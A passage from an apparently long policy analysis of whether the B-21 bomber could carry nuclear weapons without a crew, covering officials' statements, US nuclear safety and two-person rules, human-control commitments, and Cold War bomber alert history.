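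The same document calls for planners to compare crewed and remotely piloted versions of every new aircraft, using questions such as whether the mission requires extreme endurance, whether it involves high risk, and whether the risk and cost of losing the aircraft outweigh the mission. For a nuclear patrol, the need for endurance would favor a remotely piloted aircraft, but the cost of losing it would count against one. The document does not analyze that case, and it leaves the choice for each mission to the command responsible for it.

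In December 2014, an anonymous senior defence official was asked whether the new bomber could ever fly entirely without crews. Popular Science's *What's So Scary About A Nuclear-Armed Drone?* reports that he did not expect to see drones in the contested airspace where a nuclear-armed bomber might fly, and that he added that aircraft with pilots aboard land where the pilots want them to. The article goes further than the official did, concluding that on nuclear missions "it's safe to assume pilots will always be on board".

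The most often quoted remark comes from General Robin Rand, who led Global Strike Command by 2016. On September 19 of that year, the day the B-21 was named, he said on a panel at the Air Force Association's annual conference near Washington, "We're planning on being manned." Pressed further, he said that he very much liked having a man or woman "in the loop", "particularly as we do the dual-capable mission with the nuclear weapons". No other senior officer has so plainly linked wanting a pilot to nuclear weapons, and Rand expressed it as a preference.

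Rand's phrase "in the loop" could also describe a pilot at a console in Nevada, who can refuse to release a weapon as long as the link holds. He was answering a question about cockpits and evidently meant a pilot aboard, but taken literally, his words would permit a remotely piloted nuclear bomber. So would a policy that required only human control over nuclear decisions.

Randall Walden, whose office managed the bomber programme, sat on the same panel and was less committed. "Right now it's manned, with the option to do unmanned in the future," he said, according to the Air Force's account, Carr's *B-21*. He said the uncrewed option was a basic requirement but its timing was undecided. *Former B-2 Pilot to Air Force*, published the following month, mistakenly attributes the comment about timing to Rand, which makes the general seem to have both endorsed and doubted uncrewed flight.

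Since 2022, officials have said little about uncrewed nuclear missions in particular. At the B-21's unveiling on December 2, 2022, the Air Force's acquisition chief, Andrew Hunter, said the crewed version was "clearly the focus". When asked in January 2026 whether the bomber would still be optionally crewed, General Stephen Davis, who took over Global Strike Command in November 2025, called that "a future capability for the aircraft". He added that the command was planning for crews and getting them ready for Ellsworth.

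Davis brought up the nuclear mission in the same interview, The War Zone's *B-21 Raider Future Insights From Global Strike Command's Top General*, saying that bombers might have to penetrate defended airspace to deliver nuclear weapons if the president ordered it. He did not connect this with his answer about crews. As far as the public record shows, nobody in his position has repeated or withdrawn Rand's point about nuclear weapons since 2016.

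### The comparison with missiles

To answer Cartwright, anyone who defends the bomber's crew has to identify something that a bomber does and a missile does not.

The officials' main answer was that a bomber returns to base. Kowalski worried about getting an expensive aircraft back to a US base, and the anonymous official worried about where it would land. The latter also considered what might happen if an aircraft received false instructions. Iran captured a stealthy US surveillance drone, the RQ-170, in 2011, though accounts of how it did so differ. An adversary who captured an armed bomber would also have its nuclear weapons.

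A bomber may go on patrol before the president has ordered a strike, which is a stronger reply to Cartwright's comparison than any these officials gave in their quoted remarks. His comparison works for an uncrewed bomber that stays on the ground until the order arrives, but such an aircraft would lose much of a bomber's value in a crisis.

A defender of Cartwright could answer that engineers can program the aircraft to follow the crews' turn-back rule and to keep its weapons locked until a valid order arrives. The Air Force would have to trust the software to do this despite equipment faults, bad weather and enemy interference, and to land the aircraft afterwards. Kowalski asked whether the Air Force had that much confidence in its machines. No official has answered publicly, which is the main weakness in Cartwright's case. The opposing argument, "we want it back", is weak because it establishes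 only that control must be reliable, not that a person has to be in the aircraft.

### The case for pilots and the case for optional crews

At a Capitol Hill event in October 2016, former B-2 pilots made the most detailed public case for keeping crews. The Mitchell Institute, an Air Force Association think tank, had invited them to mark the fifteenth anniversary of the B-2's longest bombing mission, to Afghanistan and back. Deptula, by then the institute's dean, organized the panel. The mission lasted 70 hours, according to Breaking Defense's *Keep The Pilots For B-21*.

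Retired Colonel Melvin Deaile said, "You want a Captain Sully if something goes wrong," referring to Chesley Sullenberger, who landed a crippled airliner on the Hudson River in 2009. He also wanted at least two people aboard to handle the aircraft, and someone who could look at the target and correct its coordinates before the bombs fell. According to *Former B-2 Pilot to Air Force*, the other pilots did not disagree. They included Major General Jim Dawkins, who was then working on nuclear operations for the Joint Staff.

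Deaile's arguments do not all apply equally to nuclear missions. Having a crew check the target is more valuable in a conventional campaign, where a truck may move or an intelligence report may be wrong, than in a nuclear strike, where the crew has little freedom to depart from the plan. Having someone aboard in an emergency matters more on a nuclear mission, because a crash might scatter radioactive material even if the weapons did not detonate.

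Pilots cannot rescue every aircraft. When a B-2 crashed on takeoff from Guam in 2008, moisture in its sensors had caused them to send false data to the flight computers, and both pilots had to eject. Sullenberger's landing is one memorable success, so it doesn't show how often crews save aircraft or how often they cause the trouble. The panel also consisted of bomber pilots speaking at an event for bomber pilots. They knew the work better than anyone, but they were unlikely to recommend doing without pilots.

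The case for flying some conventional missions without a crew is easier to make. If air defences shot down an uncrewed B-21, nobody would have to rescue pilots from territory that even a stealth bomber could not cross safely. Combat search and rescue would put many more people at risk. The War Zone's *Single Pilot B-21 Raider Operations Hint At Advanced AI Capabilities* cites the 2025 B-2 raid on Iranian nuclear sites, whose planners had to arrange support from dozens of other aircraft and would have needed to prepare for rescues.

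Uncrewed flight could also spare tired crews, and it would let the Air Force move bombers between bases without pilots. The War Zone has suggested that an uncrewed B-21 could loiter for long periods inside defended airspace, gathering intelligence and relaying data between other aircraft. Unlike a pure drone, an optionally crewed bomber would let the Air Force test each of these jobs with pilots aboard, then fly without them once the systems worked.

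The benefits of flying without a crew have to be weighed against the risk of losing the aircraft. The U.S. Air Force estimates the average procurement cost of a B-21 at $692 million in 2022 dollars, and a wreck could give an adversary its stealth materials and electronics. A government might accept that risk for a conventional raid that would otherwise endanger a crew. Carrying nuclear weapons would make the potential loss much worse, while most of the benefits would stay the same, with the possible exception of longer endurance on patrol.

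### One pilot or two

In 2025 and 2026 the Air Force had a more immediate argument about who should sit in the B-21's two seats. Bussiere, then head of Global Strike Command, wanted a pilot and a weapon systems officer, who manages weapons and sensors, instead of two pilots. He wrote in an August 15, 2025 memo to the service's leaders and the head of Strategic Command that "the B-21 will be crewed by one pilot and one weapon systems officer".

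Aviation Week reported the memo in November, and the Air Force immediately described it as a recommendation. Lieutenant General Scott Pleus, the acting vice chief of staff, told The War Zone that it was "pre-decisional". Davis confirmed in January 2026 that the discussion was still going on. He said the Air Force had the same debate over the B-2 and chose two pilots partly because the aircraft were so expensive and so few.

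The Air Force announced on July 9, 2026, that it had again chosen two pilots. The only reason it gave in *Air force announces B-21 Raider crew complement* was that two pilots best suited the aircraft's missions. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Confirms Two-Pilot Crew For B-21 Raider* (2026) offers a likely explanation. With two pilots, one can sleep while the other flies on long missions, such as the flights of about 37 hours by the B-2 crews that struck Iran from Missouri. A second pilot also helps during refuelling and the attack.

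To keep the skills Bussiere wanted, the Air Force will train selected weapon systems officers as B-21 pilots. It announced a similar plan in 2020, but it is unclear whether anyone retrained under it. The Ellsworth unit, due in 2027, will receive one of the two test aircraft that were flying in July 2026. *USAF Decides Against Flying B-21 Raiders With Just One Pilot* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the service was still working out how many pilots the fleet would need.

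On a 37-hour mission, the only fully qualified pilot in Bussiere's proposed crew would have had to sleep at some point. Aviation Week expected the other officer to learn to fly the aircraft in some situations, including a landing if the pilot became incapacitated. Even so, the proposal makes sense only if the B-21 can operate for long stretches with limited supervision. The War Zone suggested that the design might also include an AI "co-pilot" that could offer tactical advice. That is plausible, but the Air Force has not confirmed it.

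The decision to have two pilots does not count against this. Airliners are highly automated and still have two pilots, partly because pilots get tired and one could fall ill. The Air Force could have a very capable autopilot and still prefer a second person who can take over from it.

Neither plan offers much evidence about flying the B-21 without a crew. Automation that lets a pilot rest can hand a problem back to the pilot, but on an uncrewed aircraft it has to solve the problem itself or pass it to someone over a radio link. Bussiere's reasoning points away from uncrewed flight. He wanted a specialist in the second seat because he thought the B-21's weapons, sensors and electronic warfare systems would give a person plenty to do, and he would have had less reason to ask for one if the aircraft could manage those systems by itself. The War Zone saw signs of advanced autonomy in his memo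 but still called fully uncrewed B-21 operations "very aspirational".

### Pledge, preference or forecast

None of the public statements is a binding pledge to rule out uncrewed flight with nuclear weapons aboard. Such a pledge would have to remain in force after the official who made it left office. Rand mentioned nuclear weapons, but he was stating a preference. The 2014 planning document dealt with nuclear strike in one heavily qualified sentence. Donley, Hunter and Davis described what the Air Force planned to build or field first, so their statements are forecasts about the aircraft's early years. The July 2026 decision carries more weight because it is an official choice, but it concerns the standard crew and includes no separate rule for nuclear missions.

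Bussiere's memo suggests that a commander's statement about the crew doesn't settle the question. He led the command that will fly the bomber, and he used the word "will" in writing to the people who could make it happen, but eleven months later they chose the other crew. Rand's remark was milder and made ten years earlier to a conference audience, so it is unlikely to bind his successors any more than the memo did.

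The senior officials quoted here generally prefer crews on nuclear missions, and the first B-21s will very likely fly with two pilots, since the Air Force has chosen that crew and is planning to train more pilots for it. It is harder to predict whether officials will still prefer crews later in the bomber's service life. Apart from Cartwright, no senior official quoted here has publicly argued that a nuclear bomber could do without a crew. But B-52s built in the early 1960s are still flying, and a B-21 delivered in 2027 could easily still be in service after everyone who has commented on it has retired.

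The B-21's requirements have included uncrewed flight from the beginning, so a later chief of staff who wanted an uncrewed nuclear version would not need to add that capability. The Air Force would still have to develop the safeguards that its planners found missing in 2014, and then certify the aircraft to carry nuclear weapons without a crew.

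## What nuclear safety rules demand of an aircraft without a crew

The Air Force must certify an aircraft, its software, its operating procedures and the people who work on it before the aircraft may carry American nuclear weapons. An uncrewed B-21 would need the same approval. The rules are written as if every aircraft has a crew, though apparently not to exclude uncrewed ones. The Defense Department's surety standards, the Air Force's design criteria and its safety rules for bombers and fighters never mention uncrewed aircraft. Working out what they would require of an uncrewed bomber means asking what each rule is for and whether anything besides a crew could do the job.

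### The surety standards

The current standards come from the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), an instruction that took effect on December 17, 2024. They call for measures to prevent:

- a nuclear yield from a weapon after an accident or after a crew has jettisoned it;
- anyone deliberately pre-arming, arming, launching or releasing a weapon without proper orders;
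- any of those steps happening by accident, in normal conditions or in credible abnormal ones;
- unauthorized access or actions, "by physical or digital means", that could lead to the loss or unauthorized use of a weapon.

Pre-arming means setting up a weapon so that releasing it will start the sequence that ends in a nuclear explosion. The instruction defines "prevent" as minimizing the possibility of an event, without "absolute assurance".

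The words about digital means are new. Air Force manuals from before the change quote an older standard, which required "adequate security" and referred to the policy on protecting weapons. The Department of Defense's press release *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards* lists integrating cybersecurity as one purpose of the revision. The revised standard would probably be the hardest for an uncrewed bomber to meet, given the hacking risk that Horowitz and colleagues describe. The older service rules stay in force until the services revise them.

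An uncrewed bomber could in principle meet all of these standards, and having pilots aboard does not guarantee that a bomber will meet them. The crew becomes important in the more detailed rules.

### Two people, both vetted

The U.S. Air Force calls the two-person rule the "two-person concept". According to its *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020, amended 2022), the aim is to minimize and detect opportunities for a lone individual to do something wrong to a nuclear weapon, by mistake or on purpose. Each member of the pair must know the safety requirements of the task, be able to spot an incorrect act promptly, and step in to stop it.

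Both people must belong to the personnel reliability program. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), amended in 2022, sets the requirements, and the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) adds the service's own. An official certifies each person and continues to monitor them. Members agree to let officials review their medical, mental health, police, employment and credit records. The official can take someone off nuclear duties during a course of medication or a stressful few weeks.

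Taking two pilots out of the aircraft would not necessarily shrink this program. Remote pilots would need certification, and the technicians who run the control link and anyone able to change the flight software probably would too. That would conflict with the Department of Defense's wish to keep the number of such positions to a minimum. The software would go through a separate certification, but it would not report worrying behaviour in colleagues, as members of the program must.

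### Coded locks and a lone sentry

The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapons Systems* (2023) calls the coded lock on a nuclear weapon a "permissive action link." The people with the weapon receive the code only when an authorized person releases it.

The United States introduced these locks because of single-seat fighters. In December 1960, members of the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy inspected NATO bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. They found allied fighter-bombers on alert at the end of a runway, carrying American nuclear bombs. The bombs were supposed to be in American custody, but in practice they were guarded by one young American sentry with a gun, who could hardly have stopped a pilot determined to take off. The committee complained to the new Kennedy administration. Agnew and engineers at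 Sandia, another weapons laboratory, promoted an electrical lock as the solution, and in June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the American nuclear weapons in NATO's forces. Strategic Air Command's bombers received locks years later.

The coded lock was therefore meant to guard against a pilot whom nobody else could restrain. It would work just as well in an aircraft without a cockpit, which makes it the easiest safeguard to carry over. But it cannot keep an aircraft on course, stop a thief from stealing the bomb, or prevent a crash from scattering plutonium.

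When U.S. Air Force evaluators assess a bomber or fighter, they must assume that someone has already opened the lock on its weapons, and the aircraft must still meet the safety criteria. For silo-based missiles, they may count the equivalent device as a safeguard, provided nobody activates it until immediately before launch. An advocate of uncrewed bombers could reasonably ask for the missile rule, since the bomber's weapons would also stay locked until an order arrived.

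### Human intent

The design criteria come closest to requiring a person in the aircraft. Both the signal that pre-arms a weapon and the weapon's release must show "unambiguous human intent". Crews express that intent through "nuclear consent", a deliberate act that gives two people control over pre-arming the weapon and unlocking the rack that holds it. In an aircraft with more than one crew member, the consent controls must be physically separate, and a different person must operate each one. On the B-2, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for U.S. Strategic Bomber Aircraft* (2024), the pilot and the mission commander have separate panels. The switches stay covered, wired shut and sealed until the crew has authority to prepare the weapons.

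A crew on the ground could give consent by radio. The Air Force already calls the people who fly its Reapers from the ground "aircrew", and two officers at separate consoles could each give consent, much as two missile officers do. Keeping the consent in force would be harder. If an aircraft loses it, U.S. Air Force criteria require any pre-arming or release in progress to pause, and the weapon cannot leave the aircraft until the crew restores consent. A crewed bomber might lose consent because somebody turned off a switch or a circuit failed, but a remotely piloted one could also lose it through jamming.

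One provision might offer a way around this. A crew dropping several weapons must normally show its intent separately for each target at the time of release. But if the crew shows its intent after reaching a set control point or region, the aircraft may "latch", or hold, that intent. The drafters presumably wrote this for a busy cockpit, but a remote crew could use it to give consent at the edge of defended airspace, before losing contact. The bomber would then behave much like a cruise missile, because nobody could withdraw consent.

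An aircraft meant to operate without a link would face a further obstacle, because the equipment that generates the pre-arming signal must not have the information it needs until it is time to use it. An uncrewed aircraft would have to receive that information by radio or carry it in some isolated form that only a valid order could open.

The manual also sets numerical limits. In normal conditions, the probability that a fault accidentally sends a pre-arming signal must be below one in a million per aircraft over its lifetime. The limit for accidentally dropping a weapon from a locked rack is also one in a million, for each place where the aircraft carries a weapon. After the crew unlocks the rack, the limit rises to one in a thousand each time. For an ICBM accidentally launching itself during normal operations, the limit is one in a trillion per missile.

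The manual has no such figure for a bomber that takes off or leaves its route by mistake, presumably because a crew flies it. In an uncrewed bomber, a software fault might start or redirect a mission, so the Air Force would probably have to set one. That limit could defensibly be looser than the ICBM's, because a bomber that took off by mistake could still land with its weapons locked.

### From the storage vault to a foreign runway

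Storage would hardly change, because the weapons sit in locked, guarded facilities and vetted people handle them in pairs whether or not the aircraft has a crew. Loading also happens on the ground, where the loading team fuels the bomber first, keeps conventional weapons off it, and checks electronically that the nuclear weapons are in a safe state. Only the seals on the consent switches would need a technical substitute. A broken seal shows somebody may have touched a switch, but a remote console sends its commands through software and radio, so the Air Force would need an equally obvious digital record of tampering.

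On ground alert, the rules start to require people whom an uncrewed bomber would not have. U.S. Air Force bomber rules require at least two qualified aircrew members to start the engines of a nuclear-loaded bomber and at least two to be aboard while it taxies. Towing also requires two people in the cockpit. An optionally crewed bomber has seats, so people could climb in for towing and engine checks. But they would have to get out before an uncrewed takeoff, so the Air Force would have to rewrite the taxiing rule.

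The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for U.S./NATO Dual Capable Aircraft* (2022), amended in December 2024, contain two measures that could also restrain a bomber with no crew aboard. When aircrew test the engines of a nuclear-loaded fighter, a physical barrier has to prevent an unauthorized takeoff. The fighter may move under its own power only after an authenticated message or when the weapon's safety requires it.

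A bomber on patrol would carry its weapons ready for a strike but still safe. The bomber rules permit this when the proper authority directs it, when commanders launch aircraft so that they survive an imminent attack, or during an authorized deployment or dispersal. People on the ground already make those decisions and plan routes that avoid populated areas as far as possible, but an uncrewed aircraft would have to stay on its route without a pilot to correct it.

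A crew that expects to lose its aircraft must make the weapons safe, lock them and, where the aircraft allows, "command disable" them, which ruins critical parts without an explosion. Remote operators could send the same commands while the link worked. If the link failed, software would have to decide whether the aircraft was about to be lost. It could disable working weapons too readily in the middle of a crisis, or act too late and leave usable weapons in the wreckage. Crews can make both mistakes too, and the rule requires them to act only "if time and conditions permit".

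Equipment alone cannot satisfy the general requirement that at least two authorized people be "present" during any operation involving a nuclear weapon. The Air Force could grant an exception for flight, or it could decide that two people watching the weapons' status on a screen counted as present. Such a screen is plausible because the Air Force's design criteria already require that operators be able to monitor a weapon's state at any point before release. But the people watching it could not smell smoke or disconnect anything by hand.

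When a strike order came, two remote officers could authenticate it as a crew would and send their consent to the aircraft. If the bomber had lost contact with them but could still receive the order, its own software might authenticate it. The rules forbid expending a nuclear weapon without a valid, authenticated order, even in an emergency, and software could follow that rule at least as strictly as people do. But no person would then act between the order and the weapon's release, so the Air Force would have to argue that the order itself supplied the human intent.

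Unlocking the weapon rack for release takes two separate human actions, which two remote operators could perform. After release, a guided bomb must already check automatically that it can reach its authorized target, and it must not arm if it cannot. Operators or software would have to relock any weapons still aboard after the strike or a recall message, as a crew does now.

The last stage is the most difficult for an uncrewed aircraft. Suppose an armed bomber with a failing engine lands at a civilian airport abroad. Its pilots, who are vetted Americans, could stay with the weapons, explain the danger to the fire crew and keep bystanders away, though they could not fight off soldiers. If the bomber had no pilots, the fire crew would be the first people to reach it. Officers working remotely could lock and disable the weapons and telephone the airport, but they could not control who approached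 the aircraft.

The U.S. Air Force lets commanders depart from most of the bomber safety rules in an emergency, but the United States must keep custody of its weapons until a valid order permits their transfer to another country's forces. Custody means responsibility for controlling a weapon, moving it and deciding who has access to it. The custody rule is meant to control access, and an uncrewed bomber at an unprepared airport would have no way to do that without people, although a lawyer might argue that the United States could keep legal responsibility with no American nearby.

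Planners could limit diversions to bases where Americans already have custody of nuclear weapons, as they do at some allied fighter bases. That would satisfy the rule but leave a damaged aircraft with fewer places to land. The defense secretary must approve in advance any dispersal that conflicts with the safety rules, and that approval is hard to arrange for an unexpected engine failure.

### Single-seat fighters and missiles

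Judged by its purpose, the two-person rule does not forbid uncrewed nuclear flight. The rule guards against one person being alone with a weapon, and an uncrewed aircraft in flight has no one aboard. The danger of one person acting alone shifts to the control station, where the same rule could apply to the operators.

The wording of the rules is harder to reconcile with uncrewed flight, since it requires two people to be present and, on bombers, two aircrew to be aboard during taxiing. But the bomber rules, as amended in May 2024, cover only the B-2 and the B-52. The Air Force has to adopt rules for the B-21 in any case, and its surety program allows departures from the two-person concept where a weapon system's own safety rules authorize them. The under secretary of defense for acquisition and sustainment approves those rules. An exception for uncrewed flight would therefore need a strong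 safety case and the Pentagon's approval, but not an act of Congress.

The rules already make exceptions for single-seat aircraft, such as the F-35A and many F-16s, whose pilots would fly nuclear missions alone. The design criteria let one person give nuclear consent if the aircraft is set up that way before the flight, and they prohibit making the change in the air. On the ground, two-person teams check the seals before and after anyone works in the cockpit. The Air Force also bars pilots with only interim reliability certification from flying single-seat aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons, presumably because there is no second person to notice a problem.

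The Air Force can also allow deviations from its design criteria. Its fighter rules refer to deviations in the F-35A that commanders had to approve before the aircraft could receive nuclear safety certification. An uncrewed bomber would need more and larger deviations, but it would not have to meet every criterion in the manual.

Single-seat fighters show that the United States does not require two people aboard a nuclear-armed aircraft, but not that it would accept having no one aboard. A lone pilot is a risk, as the inspectors saw in 1960, but he can also notice a fault, find a runway and stay with the bomb after landing. An uncrewed bomber would remove that risk but also lose the pilot's help.

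Missiles carry no crew, so their rules apply the two-person requirement where the commands originate. No single operator may be able to send the commands that authorize and launch an ICBM, and each launch control point must be able to block an unauthorized attempt. An uncrewed bomber's control stations could follow this model. It would cover the decision to release a weapon quite well, but it was not designed for a vehicle that leaves its base before anyone has decided to use its weapons.

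Like the missile rules, the fighter rules offer little precedent for an uncrewed aircraft on patrol with live weapons. At allied bases, American custodians hand over a bomb only after an authenticated execution message, and they take it back if the allied pilot does not use it. These fighters can fly with an American bomb that has not been prepared for a strike only if the president or the defense secretary approves, and the bomb stays electrically disconnected from the aircraft.

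### What "human control" covers

In recent years the United States has also publicly committed several times to human control of nuclear weapons, but these commitments do not require bombers to carry crews.

The Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review, published in October 2022, promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The promise extends beyond the president's own choice to carrying it out, but, like General Rand's remark about the B-21, it does not specify where the human must be.

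Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The January 2023 edition applies its strictest review to weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention. An uncrewed bomber attacking a target that planners had chosen years earlier might not fall into this category, even if it flew the whole mission by itself, because the directive regulates who picks the target, and people can do that without being aboard.

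In Lima on November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The brief statement has no provisions for verification. It covers only the decision, so China or the United States could build an uncrewed nuclear bomber without contradicting it.

A month later, Congress put a related principle into the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, which makes it US policy that artificial intelligence should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The previous year's act requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it changes Directive 3000.09, but neither provision requires an aircraft to have anyone aboard.

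A government could drop some of these commitments more easily than others. A new administration can replace a posture review, and the Pentagon can revise its own directive, but only Congress can change the statute. Officials have also left themselves some room to change course. In June 2025, General Bussiere of Global Strike Command said artificial intelligence would probably stay out of the human decision-making process in nuclear operations, then added "But maybe someday", according to The Aviationist's *AFGSC Commander Talks B-21 Raider, B-52J, ICBMs and AI in Nuclear Command* (2025). He did not mention whether bombers needed pilots.

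A remotely piloted bomber whose operators had to approve each release would easily comply with all of these policies. A bomber that lost contact with its operators, authenticated a strike order by itself and dropped its weapon would be a harder case. A missile's crew turns keys after the order arrives, but on this bomber software would take every step after the order. Its defenders could still say that the president had made the decision and that people had sent the order, as they do for a missile. Neither the review nor the statute settles whether the order alone would satisfy a requirement for human action in "executing" the decision.

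## What past bomber alerts show about recall and signaling

The United States began testing patrols by nuclear-armed bombers in 1958 and flew them routinely in the 1960s. It has sent bombers toward adversaries as a warning many times since. Crews flew all of these missions, so there are no uncrewed missions to compare them with. The record shows how much governments relied on being able to call bombers back, and whether the other side understood the warning. Most of the record concerns Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the US bomber force from 1946 to 1992.

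### Launch first, decide later

SAC put its first bombers on ground alert on October 1, 1957, with weapons loaded and crews ready to take off within 15 minutes. According to the command's history, Strategic Air Command (1991), 11 percent of its bombers and tankers were on alert that year, a third in 1960 and half by July 1961. Soviet ballistic missiles were about to cut warning of an attack to a fraction of an hour. Radar could raise false alarms, but a commander who waited to be certain an attack was real might lose the bombers on the ground.

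The Air Force chose to get its bombers into the air and put off the decision to attack. The 1958 *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, published by the State Department, explains the crews' turn-back rule, then called "Fail Safe". Before takeoff, crews learned the point on their route that they could not pass without the "go" word. The chief of staff wrote that nobody would want to fire missiles on an uncertain radar warning, because missiles could not turn back. He thought bombers could take off "without the slightest risk" if the alarm proved false. On March 1, 1958, he had told SAC's commander to launch the alert force automatically in a defence emergency.

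In tests, 95 percent of the aircraft received the "go" word. If that figure had held in a war, one bomber in twenty would have gone home instead of attacking. The claim about risk was too strong because it left out crashes and what Soviet commanders might do if they saw the bombers coming.

By late May the procedure had a new name, "Positive Control". President Eisenhower had asked whether bombers could wait in the air at the turn-back point, to give him more time to decide. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 367th Meeting of the National Security Council*, he was told that the Joint Chiefs liked the idea, but that war planners had already stretched almost every bomber to its maximum range with minimum fuel, so only a small part of the force had enough fuel to wait while he decided.

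According to Time's sympathetic 1958 account, *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, a crew that received the order would check it with their base, cross-check the message and radio frequency to guard against trickery, and wait for further confirmation. Time also reported that SAC's bombers had never reached their turn-back points in an emergency launch caused by unidentified radar signals. As far as the public record shows, they never did later either. Crews turned back at the end of thousands of patrols, but always in peacetime or in a crisis that stopped short of war.

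### The Soviet complaint of 1958

Christian Herter, the under secretary of state, told Eisenhower that the procedure had been public since November 1957 (*Memorandum of Conversation Between Eisenhower and Herter*). But in April 1958 the president of the United Press news agency published a dramatic account of a SAC flight, which Time called imaginary. Moscow seized on it, and on April 18 asked the UN Security Council for urgent measures to stop US bombers from flying toward Soviet borders with nuclear weapons.

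American officials treated the complaint as political theatre. In the *Central Intelligence Bulletin* (1958), the CIA interpreted it the next day as an attempt to put the United States on the defensive before a possible summit. The US reply was also partly for show. Walmsley, in *Memorandum From Walmsley (IO) to Herter*, advised that one advantage of a US resolution would be the chance to "dramatize Soviet intransigence". The United States then proposed an international inspection zone in the Arctic to guard against surprise attack.

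On May 2, ten members of the UN Security Council voted for the American proposal and the Soviet Union vetoed it, according to the council's *Eight Hundred and Seventeenth Meeting* (1958). The Soviet draft, which called on the United States to stop the flights, lost by nine votes to one, with Sweden abstaining. The American delegate, Henry Cabot Lodge, said Moscow wanted to keep the bombers on the ground as "sitting ducks for a surprise attack". His Soviet counterpart, Arkady Sobolev, warned that the flights could set off an unplanned nuclear war.

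Sobolev had a point. In March 1958, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Eisenhower privately worried that Moscow might misread an American overflight as the start of a nuclear war, because his own advisers were urging him to retaliate if Soviet aircraft seemed to be heading for the United States. Yet in May the Joint Chiefs expected no Soviet reaction to a launch under positive control, reasoning that the Soviets would not recognize it as one. Deputy Defense Secretary Donald Quarles said the operations were planned to avoid triggering Soviet early warning, but he conceded that Soviet intelligence would learn something about them and that this involved some risk.

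Those plans conflicted with the use of bombers to send a warning. According to Time, the United States had put SAC crews in the air during the 1956 Suez crisis so that they would appear on Soviet radar. A warning launch works only if the adversary sees it, but a launch meant to protect the bombers works best unseen. Radar could show Soviet officers an approaching bomber but not the crew's instructions to turn around. An adversary would have just as much trouble verifying a turn-back rule written in software.

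### Airborne alert and the Cuban crisis

SAC first tested a continuous airborne alert from September to December 1958, at Loring Air Force Base in Maine. According to Burr (2010), the crews flew over Canada and Greenland while headquarters sent them frequent radio messages that needed no answer, but a different form of message would have committed them to combat. Eisenhower did not allow the bombers to carry nuclear weapons until mid-October. John McCone, who then headed the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted to confine the test to Loring so that a crash on takeoff or landing could contaminate only one base.

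A second test in 1959 kept five B-52s in the air at all times on 24-hour flights, with ten tankers in support. SAC had logged more than 6,000 airborne alert flights by 1961, although Washington insisted on calling them "airborne indoctrination training". Air Force Global Strike Command says tight budgets kept the airborne alert from becoming fully operational until the Cuban missile crisis.

During that crisis, in October 1962, SAC went to DEFCON 2, the highest level of readiness short of a decision to go to war. Burr, in *Declassified SAC History Recounts Nuclear and Intelligence Operations during Cuban Missile Crisis*, reports that by October 24 the command had 1,436 bombers and 145 missiles ready to strike the Soviet Union. Sixty-five nuclear-armed bombers were in the air at any moment, up from about a dozen before the crisis. SAC kept this up for about a month and launched more than 2,000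 armed B-52 flights.

General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, spoke to his forces over an uncoded radio channel on October 24, and the historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali found that Soviet military intelligence had intercepted the alert order. Four days later, Nikita Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles from Cuba. Nobody can say how much the bombers contributed to his decision, because he also faced a naval blockade, a possible invasion and a far larger American missile force, and President Kennedy had secretly offered to remove US missiles from Turkey.

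The flights also carried the risk that a bomber would stray toward the Soviet Union. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan describes an armed B-52 that came within about 300 miles of Soviet territory in August 1962 after its crew made a navigational error over the Arctic. SAC decided to move the route farther away but had not done so when the Cuban Missile Crisis began, so dozens of bombers flew the old one. Kennedy later gave SAC a plaque for its perfect flight safety record during the airborne alert. In *Strategic Air Command Casualties in the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Koser counts twelve deaths in four other operations during the crisis.

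SAC went on higher alert again on October 24 and 25, 1973, when the Nixon administration feared that Soviet troops might enter the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. This time the signal was easy to see but hard to interpret. Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who attended the leadership's meetings, wrote that the alert puzzled the leaders and that they decided not to respond.

### The secret alert of October 1969

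President Nixon ordered one of these operations, officially called the Joint Chiefs of Staff Readiness Test, during the Vietnam War. Burr and Kimball (2002), in *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy*, found that the White House wanted measures that Soviet leaders would notice without becoming alarmed and that the American public and allies would not notice. The Pentagon stopped training flights, imposed radio silence, sent more missile submarines to sea and put more bombers on ground alert. It didn't tell the commanders who carried out these orders why it had issued them.

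From October 26, B-52s carrying nuclear weapons orbited over eastern Alaska. A popular account, *Operation "Giant Lance"*, describes a plan for 18 aircraft, flying six at a time. The Joint Chiefs ended the whole test on October 30.

Nixon probably wanted to frighten Moscow into pressing North Vietnam to make peace. The best evidence is the diary of his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, who wrote on October 17 that Henry Kissinger had "all sorts of signal-type activity going around the world" to jar the Soviets and the North Vietnamese. In a 1972 conversation published by the National Security Archive, Kissinger described Nixon's strategy as making the other side think "we might be 'crazy'". But State Department historians found "no definitive explanation" in the classified record, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* (2011). Haldeman's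 diary still makes signaling the most likely purpose, though it does not show what Nixon expected the Soviets to do.

The Soviet navy noticed American ships in the Gulf of Aden. The National Security Archive reports little declassified evidence that Moscow paid attention to the rest of the operation, including the bombers, and Soviet policy on Vietnam did not change. The Soviets may have missed the signal or seen it and dismissed it as a bluff. The operation puzzled even the American generals running it, so it was unlikely to convey a precise demand to Moscow in any case.

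### Engines started by mistake

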